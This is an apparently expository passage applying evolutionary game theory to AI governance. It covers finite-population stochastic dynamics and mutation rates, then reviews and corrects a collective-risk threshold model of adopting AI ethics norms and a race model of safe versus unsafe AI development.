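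ψ(k) = ψ(0) · [T⁺(0)·T⁺(1)···T⁺(k − 1)] / [T⁻(1)·T⁻(2)···T⁻(k)],

where ψ(0) is whatever makes the shares add up to 1. For the ten developers at β = 0.1, the results are:

| μ | All Unsafe | Mixed | All Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-mutation limit | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.001 | 65% | 2% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 81% | 7% |

At μ = 0.1 the industry is nearly always mixed, and on average 44% of developers are Safe. This is higher than in the rare-mutation limit only because random choice pulls the average towards one half. Unsafe stays ahead in every row because, with two strategies, μ never changes which is more common. With three or more strategies, μ can change which is most common. In *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008) found that, at least under weak selection, the condition for a strategy to be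 common is different when mutation is rare than when it is frequent.

### The gradient of selection

Many papers show, alongside or instead of the stationary distribution, a simpler quantity called the gradient of selection:

G(k) = T⁺(k) − T⁻(k).

Without mutation, the Fermi rule gives G(k) = (k/Z)·((Z − k)/Z)·tanh(β[π_S(k) − π_U(k)]/2), which has the same sign as Safe's payoff advantage, π_S(k) − π_U(k). In a very large population, G is the speed at which Safe spreads. A point where G changes from positive to negative as k rises is locally stable, because small departures from it tend to reverse. A point where G changes from negative to positive is a tipping point.

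The gradient gives the likely direction of the next change, but it can be a poor guide to which states the population occupies most often. Suppose that precautions pay off only once at least six of the ten developers take them, and that free-riding pays again once eight do. Let Safe's lead be −1 with up to five Safe developers, +1 with six or seven, and −1 with eight or nine. A plot of G would show a stable mixture with seven or eight Safe developers. But with β = 1 and μ = 0.01, the product formula puts the population in that mixture 0.4% of the time and in the all-Unsafe state 89% of the time. To reach the mixture from there, the population has to pass through five states in which Safe developers earn less than Unsafe ones.

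Tripling the lead at six and seven Safe developers, from 1 to 3, leaves the sign of G unchanged at every k, so the tipping point and the stable mixture stay where they were. But the share of time with six or more Safe developers rises from 1.4% to 32%. This is because the stationary distribution depends on the sizes of the leads added up along the whole path, and that total can't be determined from where G crosses zero.

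### How rare is rare?

Antal and colleagues require μ to be far below 1/Z², which is 0.01 for ten developers and 0.0001 for a hundred. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, bound the error of the rare-mutation limit. They measure the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true shares of time and those in the limit. In the table above, this equals the share of time in mixed states, which is 2% at μ = 0.001 and 20% at μ = 0.01. Wu and colleagues prove that, in any two-strategy game where the strategies do not stably coexist, the error stays below a chosen level ε if μ is below ε divided by a quantity that grows like Z ln Z. The value of Z ln Z is 23 for ten developers and 461 for a hundred, and the constant that multiplies it depends on the game. To keep the error under 5% in the ten-developer game, μ can be at most about 0.002,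 or one experiment in 500 decisions.

Companies probably experiment more often than the rare-mutation condition allows. Antal and colleagues expect high mutation rates wherever strategies spread by learning, because people try new things fairly often. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) adds that the condition is hard to interpret for learning, because the mutation rate is measured against how often actors revise their strategies. If each of ten developers reviews its safety policy once a year and one review in twenty is an experiment, each company experiments only once in twenty years on average. But a takeover by drift alone needs about 180 reviews across the ten developers, and about nine more experiments would occur in that time.

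The mutation rate μ must be much lower in games where the strategies coexist. A newcomer's strategy tends to spread until the population reaches a stable mixture and then stays near it, so the next newcomer arrives long before the population is uniform again. Altrock and Traulsen show that with infinite β, imitators never leave the mixture. Wu and colleagues find that μ must be below a quantity of the order of exp(−Z)/√Z, which is about 0.00001 for ten actors and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for a hundred. When selection is so weak that Zβ is around 1, the bound is less strict and roughly the same for all games.

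The rare-mutation formula can be very wrong in the snowdrift game. With ten developers and μ = 0.001, it works well at β = 0.1, because the industry is mixed only 3.5% of the time, even though four Safe developers is a stable point of the gradient. At β = 5, the formula predicts that the industry is almost always all Unsafe, which would mean that safe development fails completely, because ρ_U is nearly 500 million times ρ_S. In the full chain, however, about four in ten developers are Safe at any moment. The industry has three, four or five Safe developers 94% of the time and is all Unsafe 0.03% of the time. The formula would be roughly accurate at this β only if mutation fell to about one decision in 100 million.

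For more than two strategies, Wu and colleagues only speculate that their milder bound still holds when no mixture is stable. Frequent mutation can also produce cycles, which do not show up in the share of time a population spends in each state. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players. For some mutation rates, the strategy frequencies in an infinite population spiral into a fixed mixture. In a finite population, chance keeps pushing the frequencies away from that mixture, and cooperation and defection rise and fall in fairly regular cycles.

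### How long is the long run?

A stationary distribution describes an average over many switches between states, and the switches may be extremely slow. When mutation is rare, an all-Unsafe population waits 2/(μρ_S) steps on average for the newcomer that will convert it. Counting ten steps as one round, in which each developer decides once on average, the waits for the ten developers at μ = 0.001 are:

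| β | Rounds until all Unsafe becomes all Safe | Rounds until all Safe becomes all Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 52,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 2 million | 1,800 |

If developers reconsider their policies every month, 3,600 rounds take 300 years. An industry that starts out all Unsafe has about a 3% chance of becoming all Safe within a decade, and one that starts out all Safe has about a 6% chance of the reverse. Over any period that matters to a regulator, the best forecast is that the industry stays as it is, and the long-run figures of 67% and 33% are nearly irrelevant. More frequent experiments shorten the wait roughly in proportion, so at μ = 0.01 it falls from 300 years to about 30.

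A larger population makes the wait even longer. With 100 developers and β = 0.1, the same formula gives several hundred thousand rounds for the change from Unsafe to Safe. In general, the time to leave a stable state grows exponentially with both Z and β, because the population has to move against selection all the way to the tipping point. Predicted times are therefore very sensitive to β, which researchers can estimate only roughly by fitting the model to how people play.

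In *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012) studied how long a population takes to get close to its stationary distribution from a given starting state. They found that stronger selection has opposite effects on this time and on the time a population without mutation takes to become uniform. In a coordination game, strong selection drives the population quickly to the nearer uniform state and then holds it there, so the population becomes uniform sooner but takes longer to approach the stationary distribution. In a coexistence game, strong selection quickly brings the population to the mixture where it will spend most of its time, so it approaches the stationary distribution sooner, but uniformity becomes almost unreachable.

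The approach to the stationary distribution often has two stages. *When the mean is not enough* (2015) describes how, with rare mutation, the probabilities first settle quickly into a pattern that depends on where the population began, and only later move to the stationary distribution. The first stage is usually the relevant one for policy. The starting point and the tipping point determine its outcome, so getting an industry past the tipping point once could have a longer-lasting effect than any change in its long-run shares.

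### Letting the noise vanish

Economists studied long-run behaviour with a different method. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), and in work by Peyton Young at about the same time, actors move towards the strategy that does better, and experiments are the main source of noise. Both identify the stochastically stable states, which are those where the population still spends a positive share of its time as the probability of an experiment goes to zero.

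The population's long-run behaviour depends on how many developers must experiment at about the same time to leave each state. In the ten-developer game, Safe earns more once eight developers use it, so it takes eight experiments to leave the all-Unsafe state but only three to leave the all-Safe state. If experiments become ten times rarer, leaving all-Unsafe becomes 100 million times rarer, and leaving all-Safe only a thousand times rarer. As the rate of experiments approaches zero, the share of time the industry spends Unsafe approaches 100%, compared with the 67% that noisy copying gives at β = 0.1.

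Noisy copying gives a less extreme answer because a single experiment can be enough to shift the population. One Safe newcomer may spread through a run of copying mistakes, even though each mistake goes against the payoffs. Fudenberg and Imhof trace another difference to the same cause. With noisy copying, doubling the rate of one kind of experiment changes the long-run shares. In the economists' models, it has no effect in the limit, provided that neither kind becomes infinitely rarer than the other. As β grows, the two approaches converge on the same state, since exp(7β) goes to infinity.

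The long-run outcome also depends on who plays whom. Fudenberg and Imhof consider an odd number of actors on a circle who play only their two neighbours and choose the best reply to them. If developers were arranged this way and one experimented with Unsafe, each of its neighbours would face one Safe and one Unsafe rival, and Unsafe is the better reply to that mix. One experiment could therefore convert the whole circle to Unsafe, while a lone Safe developer would convert nobody, so the industry would again be all Unsafe in the limit.

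Random pairing can favour the better outcome instead. In *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players*, each actor meets one randomly chosen opponent rather than everyone. If two actors experiment with the strategy that pays best when shared and happen to meet, they earn more than anyone else, and the whole population may copy them. With a fixed number of actors and vanishing mutation, the population uses this strategy almost all the time in the long run. The order of the limits matters, because if the mutation rate is fixed, however low, and the population is large enough, only a small fraction use the strategy in the long run.

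Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, criticise the economists' models for how long they take. They distinguish four time horizons, one of which is the "ultralong run", when random shocks have moved the population back and forth so often that its history no longer matters. The economists' models reach it very slowly because they need several simultaneous experiments. In Binmore and Samuelson's model, learning itself is noisy, so one experiment is enough and the wait can be much shorter.

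The learning rule can also reverse the outcome. Under an aspiration rule, an actor abandons its strategy if its latest payoff, plus a random shock, falls short of an aspiration level, and then copies someone at random. The outcome depends on how often actors abandon each strategy, which need not follow average payoffs. Suppose that the ten developers' game is played in a large population, that developers aspire to a payoff of 3 and that the shocks are small. An Unsafe developer earns 2 to 3, so it is nearly always dissatisfied, while a Safe developer is satisfied whenever more than three-quarters of its rivals are Safe. Developers in an all-Unsafe industry then keep switching at random until the Safe share happens to pass three-quarters, after which Safe developers stop switching. Safe wins in the ultralong run, although Unsafe is risk-dominant and would win under the Fermi rule.

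## A threshold model of adopting AI ethics norms

So far every payoff has come from two developers meeting, but the benefit of some norms depends on how many developers follow them. If one laboratory shares reports of dangerous incidents, little changes, but once enough do so, all of them are safer, including those that shared nothing. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, use a game of this kind to ask when voluntary AI ethics guidelines will spread. They count 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments, professional associations and others, often with no effective means of enforcement.

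An actor in the model cooperates by adopting a norm and accepting the burden of following it, and defects by ignoring it. The actors could be research groups, companies or states. The paper's example is UNESCO, whose 193 member states were due to vote on a recommendation on AI ethics.

### A game from climate research

The game is a collective-risk dilemma, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues devised in 2008 to study dangerous climate change. Abou Chakra and Traulsen describe the experiment in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (2012). Each of six players started with 20 units of money, worth €2 apiece, and could pay 0, 1 or 2 units into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account ended up with at least half of the group's money, the players kept whatever they had left. If not, they all lost it with a fixed probability. Players paid in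 more when this probability was high, but most groups narrowly missed the target, which is the worst possible result because they had paid and still risked losing the rest.

In 2011 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reduced the game to a single round with two strategies, which spread by imitation through a finite population. They found that groups coordinate best when they are small, the risk is high and the target is demanding, and they argued for many local agreements rather than one that covers everybody.

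LaCroix and Mohseni bring this game to AI norms. Their model forms random groups of N actors from a population of Z = 100. Every actor has an endowment of 1, and a cooperator spends c of it. A group succeeds if at least a share p* of its members cooperate. In whole members this is n*, which is p* × N rounded up. If fewer cooperate, every member loses a share m of its endowment with probability r. Both r and m stand for what the actors believe, which may differ from the true risk. The expected payoffs are:

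| | Group succeeds | Group fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 1 − c | 1 − c − rm |
| **Defector** | 1 | 1 − rm |

Actors then copy one another using the Fermi rule with β = 5, and one decision in ten is random (μ = 0.10).

Only the product rm enters the payoffs. A 1% chance of losing half the endowment therefore gives the same incentive as a 50% chance of losing 1% of it, which is a strong assumption about how people respond to rare catastrophes.

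### When one more cooperator matters

Within any one group, a defector earns c more than a cooperator. Cooperators can still earn more on average, because a group with a cooperator in it is more likely to succeed. To see by how much, consider an actor whose N − 1 fellow members have already chosen. If n* or more of them cooperate, the group succeeds without its help. If fewer than n* − 1 cooperate, the group fails whatever it does. Its choice matters only when exactly n* − 1 of the others cooperate, and cooperating then saves it an expected loss of rm. Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors when

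rm × P(exactly n* − 1 of the N − 1 others cooperate) > c.

If a share x of a large population cooperates, this probability is

[(N − 1)! / ((n* − 1)! (N − n*)!)] · x^(n* − 1) · (1 − x)^(N − n*).

In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition for the version in which a failed group can lose everything. An actor whose choice decides the result is called pivotal. LaCroix and Mohseni compare large groups to elections, where a single vote hardly ever decides the result.

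Suppose groups have five members, three of whom must cooperate, and rm is 0.5. The probability that exactly two of the other four cooperate is 6x²(1 − x)². At c = 0.1, cooperating earns more than free-riding if this probability exceeds 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which happens when between 24% and 76% of the population cooperate. Below 24%, a cooperator's contribution usually goes to a group that fails anyway, and cooperation dies out. Above 76%, most groups already have enough cooperators, so free-riding earns more. The 24% point is a tipping point, as in the stag hunt, and the 76% point is a stable mixture, as in the snowdrift game. In that mixture, about 91% of groups succeed and actors earn 0.88 on average, compared with 0.9 if everyone cooperated and 0.5 if nobody did.

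If the cost doubles to 0.2, the pivotal probability has to exceed 0.4, but its maximum is 0.375, so only universal defection is stable. The condition depends on the ratio of c to rm, so halving the cost has the same effect on the tipping point as doubling the perceived stakes. Either change would lower it from 24% to 15% in the game with c = 0.1.

The threshold has a less simple effect. With c = 0.1, rm = 0.5 and five members:

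| Cooperators needed | Tipping point | Stable mixture | Groups that succeed in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 55% | 87% |
| 3 | 24% | 76% | 91% |
| 4 | 45% | 94% | 97% |

LaCroix and Mohseni stress that demanding thresholds make cooperation less likely to start, while Santos and Pacheco stress that strict targets help. This table is consistent with both claims, since a stricter threshold is harder to reach from below, but a population that gets past the tipping point ends up with more cooperators and fewer failures.

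In practice, nobody tells laboratories how many of them must follow a norm before it works. Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated the ten-round game with a target that varied at random. In one setting, groups reached a known target 95% of the time. A little uncertainty about the target lowered this to 80%, and more uncertainty lowered it to 50%. The players could also respond to what the group had contributed so far. When the risk was high, the strategy that came to dominate was to contribute nothing in the first half of the game and the maximum in every round of the second half. If laboratories behaved like this, even an industry that was going to meet the target would appear indifferent for years.

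### Four kinds of outcome

LaCroix and Mohseni sort their results into four kinds:

- Universal defection is the only stable state.
- Universal defection and a mixture are both stable, and the population spends most of its time near universal defection.
- The same two states are stable, but the population spends most of its time near the mixture.
- Universal cooperation is the only stable state.

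They count the last two as successes and say that universal cooperation is rare. If n* is smaller than N, nobody is pivotal in a population of cooperators, so a player does better by defecting. If n* equals N and N is at least 2, nobody is pivotal in a population of defectors, so a player does no better by cooperating. Under the pivotal condition, universal cooperation can therefore be the sole stable state of a large population only if the norm has no cost or each "group" has a single member.

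The list omits a fifth kind of outcome, in which the population settles in a mixture of cooperators and defectors wherever it starts. This happens when one cooperator is enough to meet the threshold and c is below rm. A lone cooperator among defectors is then certain to be pivotal, so universal defection is unstable. The paper's figures include an example, groups of two with p* = 0.5.

### What noise adds

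According to the paper's abstract, stochastic effects "can help make cooperation viable". In this model, they do so by moving the population out of universal defection. Under the replicator equation, a population playing the five-member game always returns to universal defection if fewer than 24% of its members cooperate.

Experiments can carry the population past the tipping point. Suppose 10 of the 100 actors cooperate, with c = 0.1 and β = 5. By copying alone, the population gains a cooperator with probability 0.037 per step and loses one with probability 0.054. At μ = 0.10, the probability of a loss stays at 0.054, but the probability of a gain rises to 0.078, because nine-tenths of the actors are defectors and half of their experiments turn them into cooperators. The population therefore tends to grow more cooperative at every point from zero upwards, and it passes the tipping point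 after about nine rounds of decisions. It then stays near 69 cooperators, fewer than the 76 that payoffs alone would give, because at that level experiments mostly turn cooperators into defectors.

So at the paper's settings, noise removes the barrier rather than just helping the population jump over it now and then. This happens only if the rate of experiments is high and payoffs favour cooperation somewhere above the barrier.

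LaCroix and Mohseni state that their qualitative results hold for any positive, finite β and any μ between 0 and 1. This is true of the sign of the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors, which depends on neither parameter, but not of the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run. For example, a cost of 0.15 puts the tipping point at 34% and the stable mixture at 66%. With β = 5 and μ = 0.001, all 100 actors defect about 90% of the time, and cooperators practically never form a majority. Raising μ to 0.10 brings the average to about 59 cooperators. This moves the result from the paper's second kind of outcome (failure) to its third (success), although the norm is the same.

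The time spent in universal cooperation also depends on the intensity of selection, β. At the same cost and in the limit of rare mutation, the population spends about 8% of its time there when β is 0.5 and practically none when β is 5.

Noise can also do harm. In Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations, groups reached the target less often when players made more errors in copying strategies. Their players had to time their contributions over ten rounds, so a random change could spoil a plan that worked, whereas in the one-round game a random change either adds or removes a cooperator.

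### Do small groups help?

LaCroix and Mohseni find the effect of group size the most surprising. A member of a large group is rarely pivotal, and by the law of large numbers every large group has about the same share of cooperators, so cooperators and defectors face nearly the same chance of failure while only the cooperators pay. The pivotal condition puts numbers on this for p* = 0.5:

| Group size | Cooperators needed | Highest c/rm at which cooperating can pay | Average pivotal probability over all mixtures |
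|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

A norm that costs a quarter of the expected loss it prevents could thus persist in groups of ten but not in groups of twenty. Part of the drop from groups of two to groups of five occurs instead because a group of two needs only one volunteer.

If every share of cooperators from 0 to 100% is weighted equally, the last column is exactly 1/N for any threshold. This value also determines which of the two uniform states is more common in the long run. When mutation is rare and the population is large, universal cooperation is more common than universal defection if rm/N exceeds c.

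LaCroix and Mohseni overstate the effect of group size when they claim that a larger group weakens selection for cooperation in every state and for all parameter values. With 70% cooperators and p* = 0.5, the pivotal probability rises from 0.189 in groups of four to 0.265 in groups of five. This happens because half of five rounds up to three, so a group of five needs 60% of its members to cooperate. In a population this cooperative, the stricter requirement makes each member's cooperation more likely to be needed. When p* × N is a whole number for both group sizes, the pivotal probability is lower in the larger group at every mixture of cooperators and defectors.

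Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations, which used richer strategies, had a similar result. Players began to contribute at a lower level of risk when their groups were smaller.

A more serious difficulty is that the model assumes each group bears only the consequences of its own failure. This may fit a research laboratory whose reputation depends on its own conduct, but it doesn't fit a hazard that one careless developer could inflict on everyone. The group whose cooperation matters is then the whole industry, and policymakers can't reduce the group size N by having developers sign separate agreements in groups of five.

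### Correcting the equations

The technical appendix of the preprint contains several slips that would mislead anyone who tried to reproduce the results. The most important concerns the average payoffs. A cooperator always has itself in its group, so the correct averages run over the other N − 1 members:

Π_C = the sum, for j from 0 to N − 1, of P(j of the others cooperate) × (a cooperator's payoff with j + 1 cooperators in the group)

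A defector's expected payoff is Π_D = the sum, for j from 0 to N − 1, of P(j of the others cooperate) × (a defector's payoff with j cooperators in the group).

The appendix instead weights payoffs by the share of cooperators or defectors in the whole group, without dividing by x for cooperators and by 1 − x for defectors. Its weights therefore add up to x and 1 − x rather than 1. For a norm with no cost and no benefit, everyone earns 1, but the printed formulas give cooperators x and defectors 1 − x, so the more common strategy seems to earn more. Universal cooperation would then be stable for every cost below 1. The paper's figures show stable mixtures of cooperators and defectors, which suggests that its simulations used the correct averages and that the error is only in the write-up. However, the proof of the group-size result relies on the faulty weights.

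The probability of gaining a cooperator also has a reversed sign, which makes cooperation spread more slowly the better it pays. With k cooperators it should be

T⁺(k) = (1 − μ) · (k/Z) · ((Z − k)/(Z − 1)) · 1/(1 + exp(−β[Π_C − Π_D])) + (μ/2) · (Z − k)/Z.

The appendix also omits the final factor, (Z − k)/Z. Without it, a population of 100 could end up with 101 cooperators. T⁻(k), the probability of losing a cooperator, has the same two faults. Its exponent should be +β[Π_C − Π_D], and its mutation term should be (μ/2) · k/Z.

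Finally, in the appendix, successful groups receive a failed group's reduced endowment on top of their normal payoff, and failed groups receive nothing. The earlier payoff table uses the definition in the paper's main text.

### Five morals

LaCroix and Mohseni advise people who write AI guidelines to keep the cost of cooperating low, aim for small and decentralised groups, make participation voluntary, estimate the risks and consequences of failure accurately, and avoid combining many proposals into one.

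The advice on cost follows directly from the model, since a higher c makes cooperation less favorable in every state. The model supports the advice on small groups only as a tendency, and only if each group bears its own losses.

The model also supports part of the advice on risk, because a higher perceived rm widens the range in which cooperation is worthwhile. LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the consequences may do less harm than understating them. But when a group needs at least two cooperators, being the first is never worthwhile, however high the perceived risk, because one cooperator can't save the group. The model also doesn't include anything that would penalise exaggeration, such as actors who stop believing warnings.

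The model assigns actors to groups at random, so it does not include voluntary participation. LaCroix and Mohseni argue separately that if cooperators can choose one another as partners, they meet more often than they would by chance, and this kind of correlation is known to favour cooperation.

A small extension shows how much correlation the argument requires. Suppose that an actor ends up in a group entirely of its own kind with probability a, and in a random group otherwise. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff when a + (1 − a) × the pivotal probability exceeds c/rm. In the game with c = 0.1 and rm = 0.5, this holds in every state if a is above 0.2, even for the first few cooperators. Sorting would thus solve a problem that otherwise takes a great deal of noise to solve. But it requires cooperators to recognise one another, and a signature on a set of principles is weak evidence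 of how a company will behave. LaCroix and Mohseni acknowledge in a footnote that signals that are easy to send can be dishonest.

The model has only one norm, so the warning against combining proposals also comes from outside it. The argument is that an actor can't be more likely to fulfil a whole list of policies than any single item on it. That is true as a matter of probability, but the pivotal condition doesn't always favour a piecemeal approach.

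Suppose groups of five need three cooperators, and two norms each prevent an expected loss of 0.4, one at a cost of 0.05 and the other at a cost of 0.16. The lower-cost norm can survive alone, but the other can't, because its ratio of cost to benefit is 0.4 and the limit is 0.375. If actors must adopt both or neither, and the losses add up, the ratio for the package is 0.21/0.8, or about 0.26, so both norms can survive together. However, the tipping point for the package is 30% of the population, compared with 17% for the lower-cost norm alone. Starting with modest proposals makes it easier to get going, as LaCroix and Mohseni say, but some worthwhile norms may never spread unless they are packaged with lower-cost ones.

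LaCroix and Mohseni recommended that UNESCO set a short list of modest goals and provide a loose framework that each state could fill in for itself, as Canadian provinces do within their federation. They doubted that UNESCO's document would be much more effective than its 84 predecessors. All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. In the model, this is universal cooperation in a very large group, which should be nearly impossible if cooperating requires any sacrifice. Most likely, voting for the text required almost none, and the real sacrifice lies in following it. If so, the model applies to compliance, and counting signatures can't test it.

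### When risk and cost respond to cooperation

LaCroix and Mohseni hold the risk and the cost fixed while cooperation spreads. In practice, a norm that most companies follow may reduce the danger and become cheaper to follow, for example because suppliers start to sell the necessary tools. Wang and colleagues add both effects to the same game, in an infinite population that follows the replicator equation. Risk rises when defectors are common and falls when cooperators are common. Cost varies between a minimum and a maximum, and it rises with defection and risk.

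Universal defection, with risk and cost both at their maximum, is stable for all parameter values, even when the danger is extreme, again because a lone cooperator is never pivotal. Depending on how strong the feedbacks are, there may also be one or two stable states with cooperators. The starting levels of cooperation, risk and cost then determine which stable state the population reaches.

In the numerical examples, groups of eight need five cooperators, each member has an endowment of 2, and the cost of cooperating lies between 0.1 and 0.3. If risk stays at its maximum, the pivotal condition puts the stable mixture at 77% cooperators when the cost is 0.3 and at 86% when it is 0.1. For some feedback strengths both mixtures are stable, so two industries with identical rules could settle at different costs.

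Feedback on risk can also limit cooperation. In one example, defectors raise risk at a rate of 0.7 and cooperators lower it at a rate of 0.3, so risk stays constant only when 70% of the population cooperate. If more than 70% cooperate, risk falls until cooperating is no longer worthwhile, and some cooperators defect. If fewer do, risk rises and some defectors return to cooperating. The population settles at 70% cooperators, with a risk of about 22% according to the formula for this state.

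The share of cooperators in this state depends only on the two rates, not on the cost of following the norm. A subsidy that halved the lowest possible cost would therefore leave 70% cooperating but halve the remaining risk to 11%. A regulator who judged the subsidy by the number of companies following the norm would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, distinguish two kinds of cooperator. Ordinary cooperators contribute to a public good. Protective cooperators also pay to run a safeguard, which shields everyone in the group, including defectors, once enough members take part to form a quorum. A joint monitoring centre for AI incidents might work like this. The danger grows with the number of defectors in the group. A protective cooperator does better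 than an ordinary one only if the loss it expects to prevent by completing the quorum exceeds its extra cost, which is another form of the pivotal condition.

In the main example, groups have five members and a quorum of two. A stable mixture of protective cooperators and defectors exists if the safeguard removes at least 53% of the risk. When it removes 70%, the mixture is 45% protective cooperators and 55% defectors, with no ordinary cooperators. The minimum reduction needed for a stable mixture rises to 66% with a quorum of three and 83% with a quorum of four.

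Yet even a perfect safeguard gives the first protective cooperator in a population of defectors no advantage, because one member can't activate it. Making the safeguard more effective can therefore create a better state that a population of defectors has no way to reach. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both leave out chance and experiments, which carry a population out of universal defection in LaCroix and Mohseni's model.

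## A race model of safe and unsafe development

In the threshold game, adopting a norm lowers an actor's payoff but doesn't make it fall behind anyone. For a company building AI, falling behind may be the biggest disadvantage of being careful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) centres on this disadvantage, modelling teams that race for a prize and move faster if they skip precautions. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not* (2020), adds that belief in a race can create one, even if there was none at first.

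### Rounds, speed and a prize

Two teams compete to dominate an AI application that takes W rounds to develop. In each round, they sell intermediate products and split a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish also wins a prize B, which is much larger than b. If both teams finish together, they share the prize.

A team that plays Safe incurs a cost c in each round and moves at speed 1. A team that plays Unsafe avoids this cost and moves at speed s, so it needs only W/s rounds to finish. In each round, however, there is a probability p_fo that someone discovers the missing precautions, in which case the team earns nothing that round. A team that always plays Unsafe also has a probability p_r of suffering a setback and losing everything it has earned, including the prize. This probability is halved for a team that plays Unsafe half the time.

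Before any setback, the payoffs for one round are:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo)·b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − p_fo)·sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²)·b/2 |

The top row includes p_fo·b because a safe team gets the whole market when its rival's product fails inspection. Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. With these values and p_fo = 0.5, Safe earns 1 against Safe and 1.8 against Unsafe, while Unsafe earns 1.2 against Safe and 1.5 against Unsafe.

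An Always Safe (AS) team plays Safe in every round, and an Always Unsafe (AU) team never does. Their average payoffs per round over the whole race are:

π(AS,AS) = B/(2W) + π(Safe,Safe)

π(AS,AU) = π(Safe,Unsafe)

π(AU,AS) = (1 − p_r)·[sB/W + π(Unsafe,Safe)]

π(AU,AU) = (1 − p_r)·[sB/(2W) + π(Unsafe,Unsafe)]

An AS team never wins the prize against an AU team, because the AU team always finishes first. B is multiplied by s because an unsafe race lasts only W/s rounds, so the prize is spread over fewer rounds. A third strategy, Conditionally Safe (CS), starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

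### The short race

Han and colleagues call a race short when B/W is much larger than b. In their main example W is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per round and the market only 4. "Short" therefore describes the size of the prize relative to current income as much as it describes time. The round payoffs hardly matter in such a race, and in multiples of B/W the game becomes:

| | Rival is AS | Rival is AU |
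|---|---|---|
| **AS** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **AU** | (1 − p_r)s | (1 − p_r)s/2 |

The result does not depend on the chance of detection, because a team that fails an inspection loses one round's income but stays in the race for the prize. Even certain detection would not deter it. The result is the same if a detected team also loses its income in later rounds.

All teams earn more under universal safety than under universal unsafety when 1/2 > (1 − p_r)s/2, which gives

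**p_r > 1 − 1/s.**

AS is risk-dominant over AU, meaning that it does better against an even mix of the two, when 1/2 + 0 > (1 − p_r)s + (1 − p_r)s/2. The right-hand side is 3(1 − p_r)s/2, so the condition is

**p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).**

CS has the same boundary in a short race. At s = 1.5 the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78, and they divide the possible levels of risk into three zones:

- In the *innovation zone*, below 0.33, imitation makes teams unsafe, and they earn more than they would if all were safe.
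- In the *dilemma zone*, between 0.33 and 0.78, imitation still makes them unsafe, but they would earn more if all were safe.
- In the *compliance zone*, above 0.78, imitation favours safety, which is also what pays best.

Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should enforce safety only in the dilemma zone. Enforcement would change nothing in the compliance zone and would eliminate the gains from speed in the innovation zone.

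Both boundaries move with the speed advantage:

| s | Safety pays better for all above | AS is risk-dominant above | Width of the dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

The dilemma zone has a width of 2/(3s), so it is widest when skipping precautions brings only a small gain in speed. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about 20% extra computing power. If speed were proportional to computing power and monitoring were the only precaution, this would correspond to s = 1.2. Teams would then race unsafely at any setback risk up to 72%, although they would be better off developing safely at any risk above 17%.

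The innovation zone depends on averaging payoffs per round, which makes a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time worth 50% more. This is reasonable if teams run one race after another, since those who finish sooner can start on the next prize. If there is only one prize, two unsafe teams collect (1 − p_r)B/2 each and two safe teams collect B/2 each, so safety is better for the teams at any risk above zero, ignoring the cost of waiting.

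That cost may be small. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI laboratories that choose their best speed instead of imitating, and assumes they discount the future by 0.25% a month. At this rate, winning in 12 months instead of 18 makes a prize worth only 1.5% more, and the innovation zone would end at a setback risk of about 1.5% instead of 33%.

### How an unsafe industry could become safe

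Against a safe rival, AS earns 1/2 and AU earns (1 − p_r)s, so universal safety is an equilibrium once p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(2s). This third boundary is 0.67 at s = 1.5. It splits the dilemma zone into a prisoner's dilemma below 0.67 and a stag hunt above it:

| p_r | AU against AS | AU against AU | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Unsafe is better for each team and for all |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | Prisoner's dilemma |
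| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Stag hunt, AU risk-dominant |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Stag hunt, AS risk-dominant |

In every row, AS earns 0.5 against itself and nothing against AU. A population in which everyone is unsafe is therefore stable unless a setback is certain, including throughout the compliance zone. Imitation "selects" safety in that zone only in the sense that a population with rare mutation is safe most of the time in the long run.

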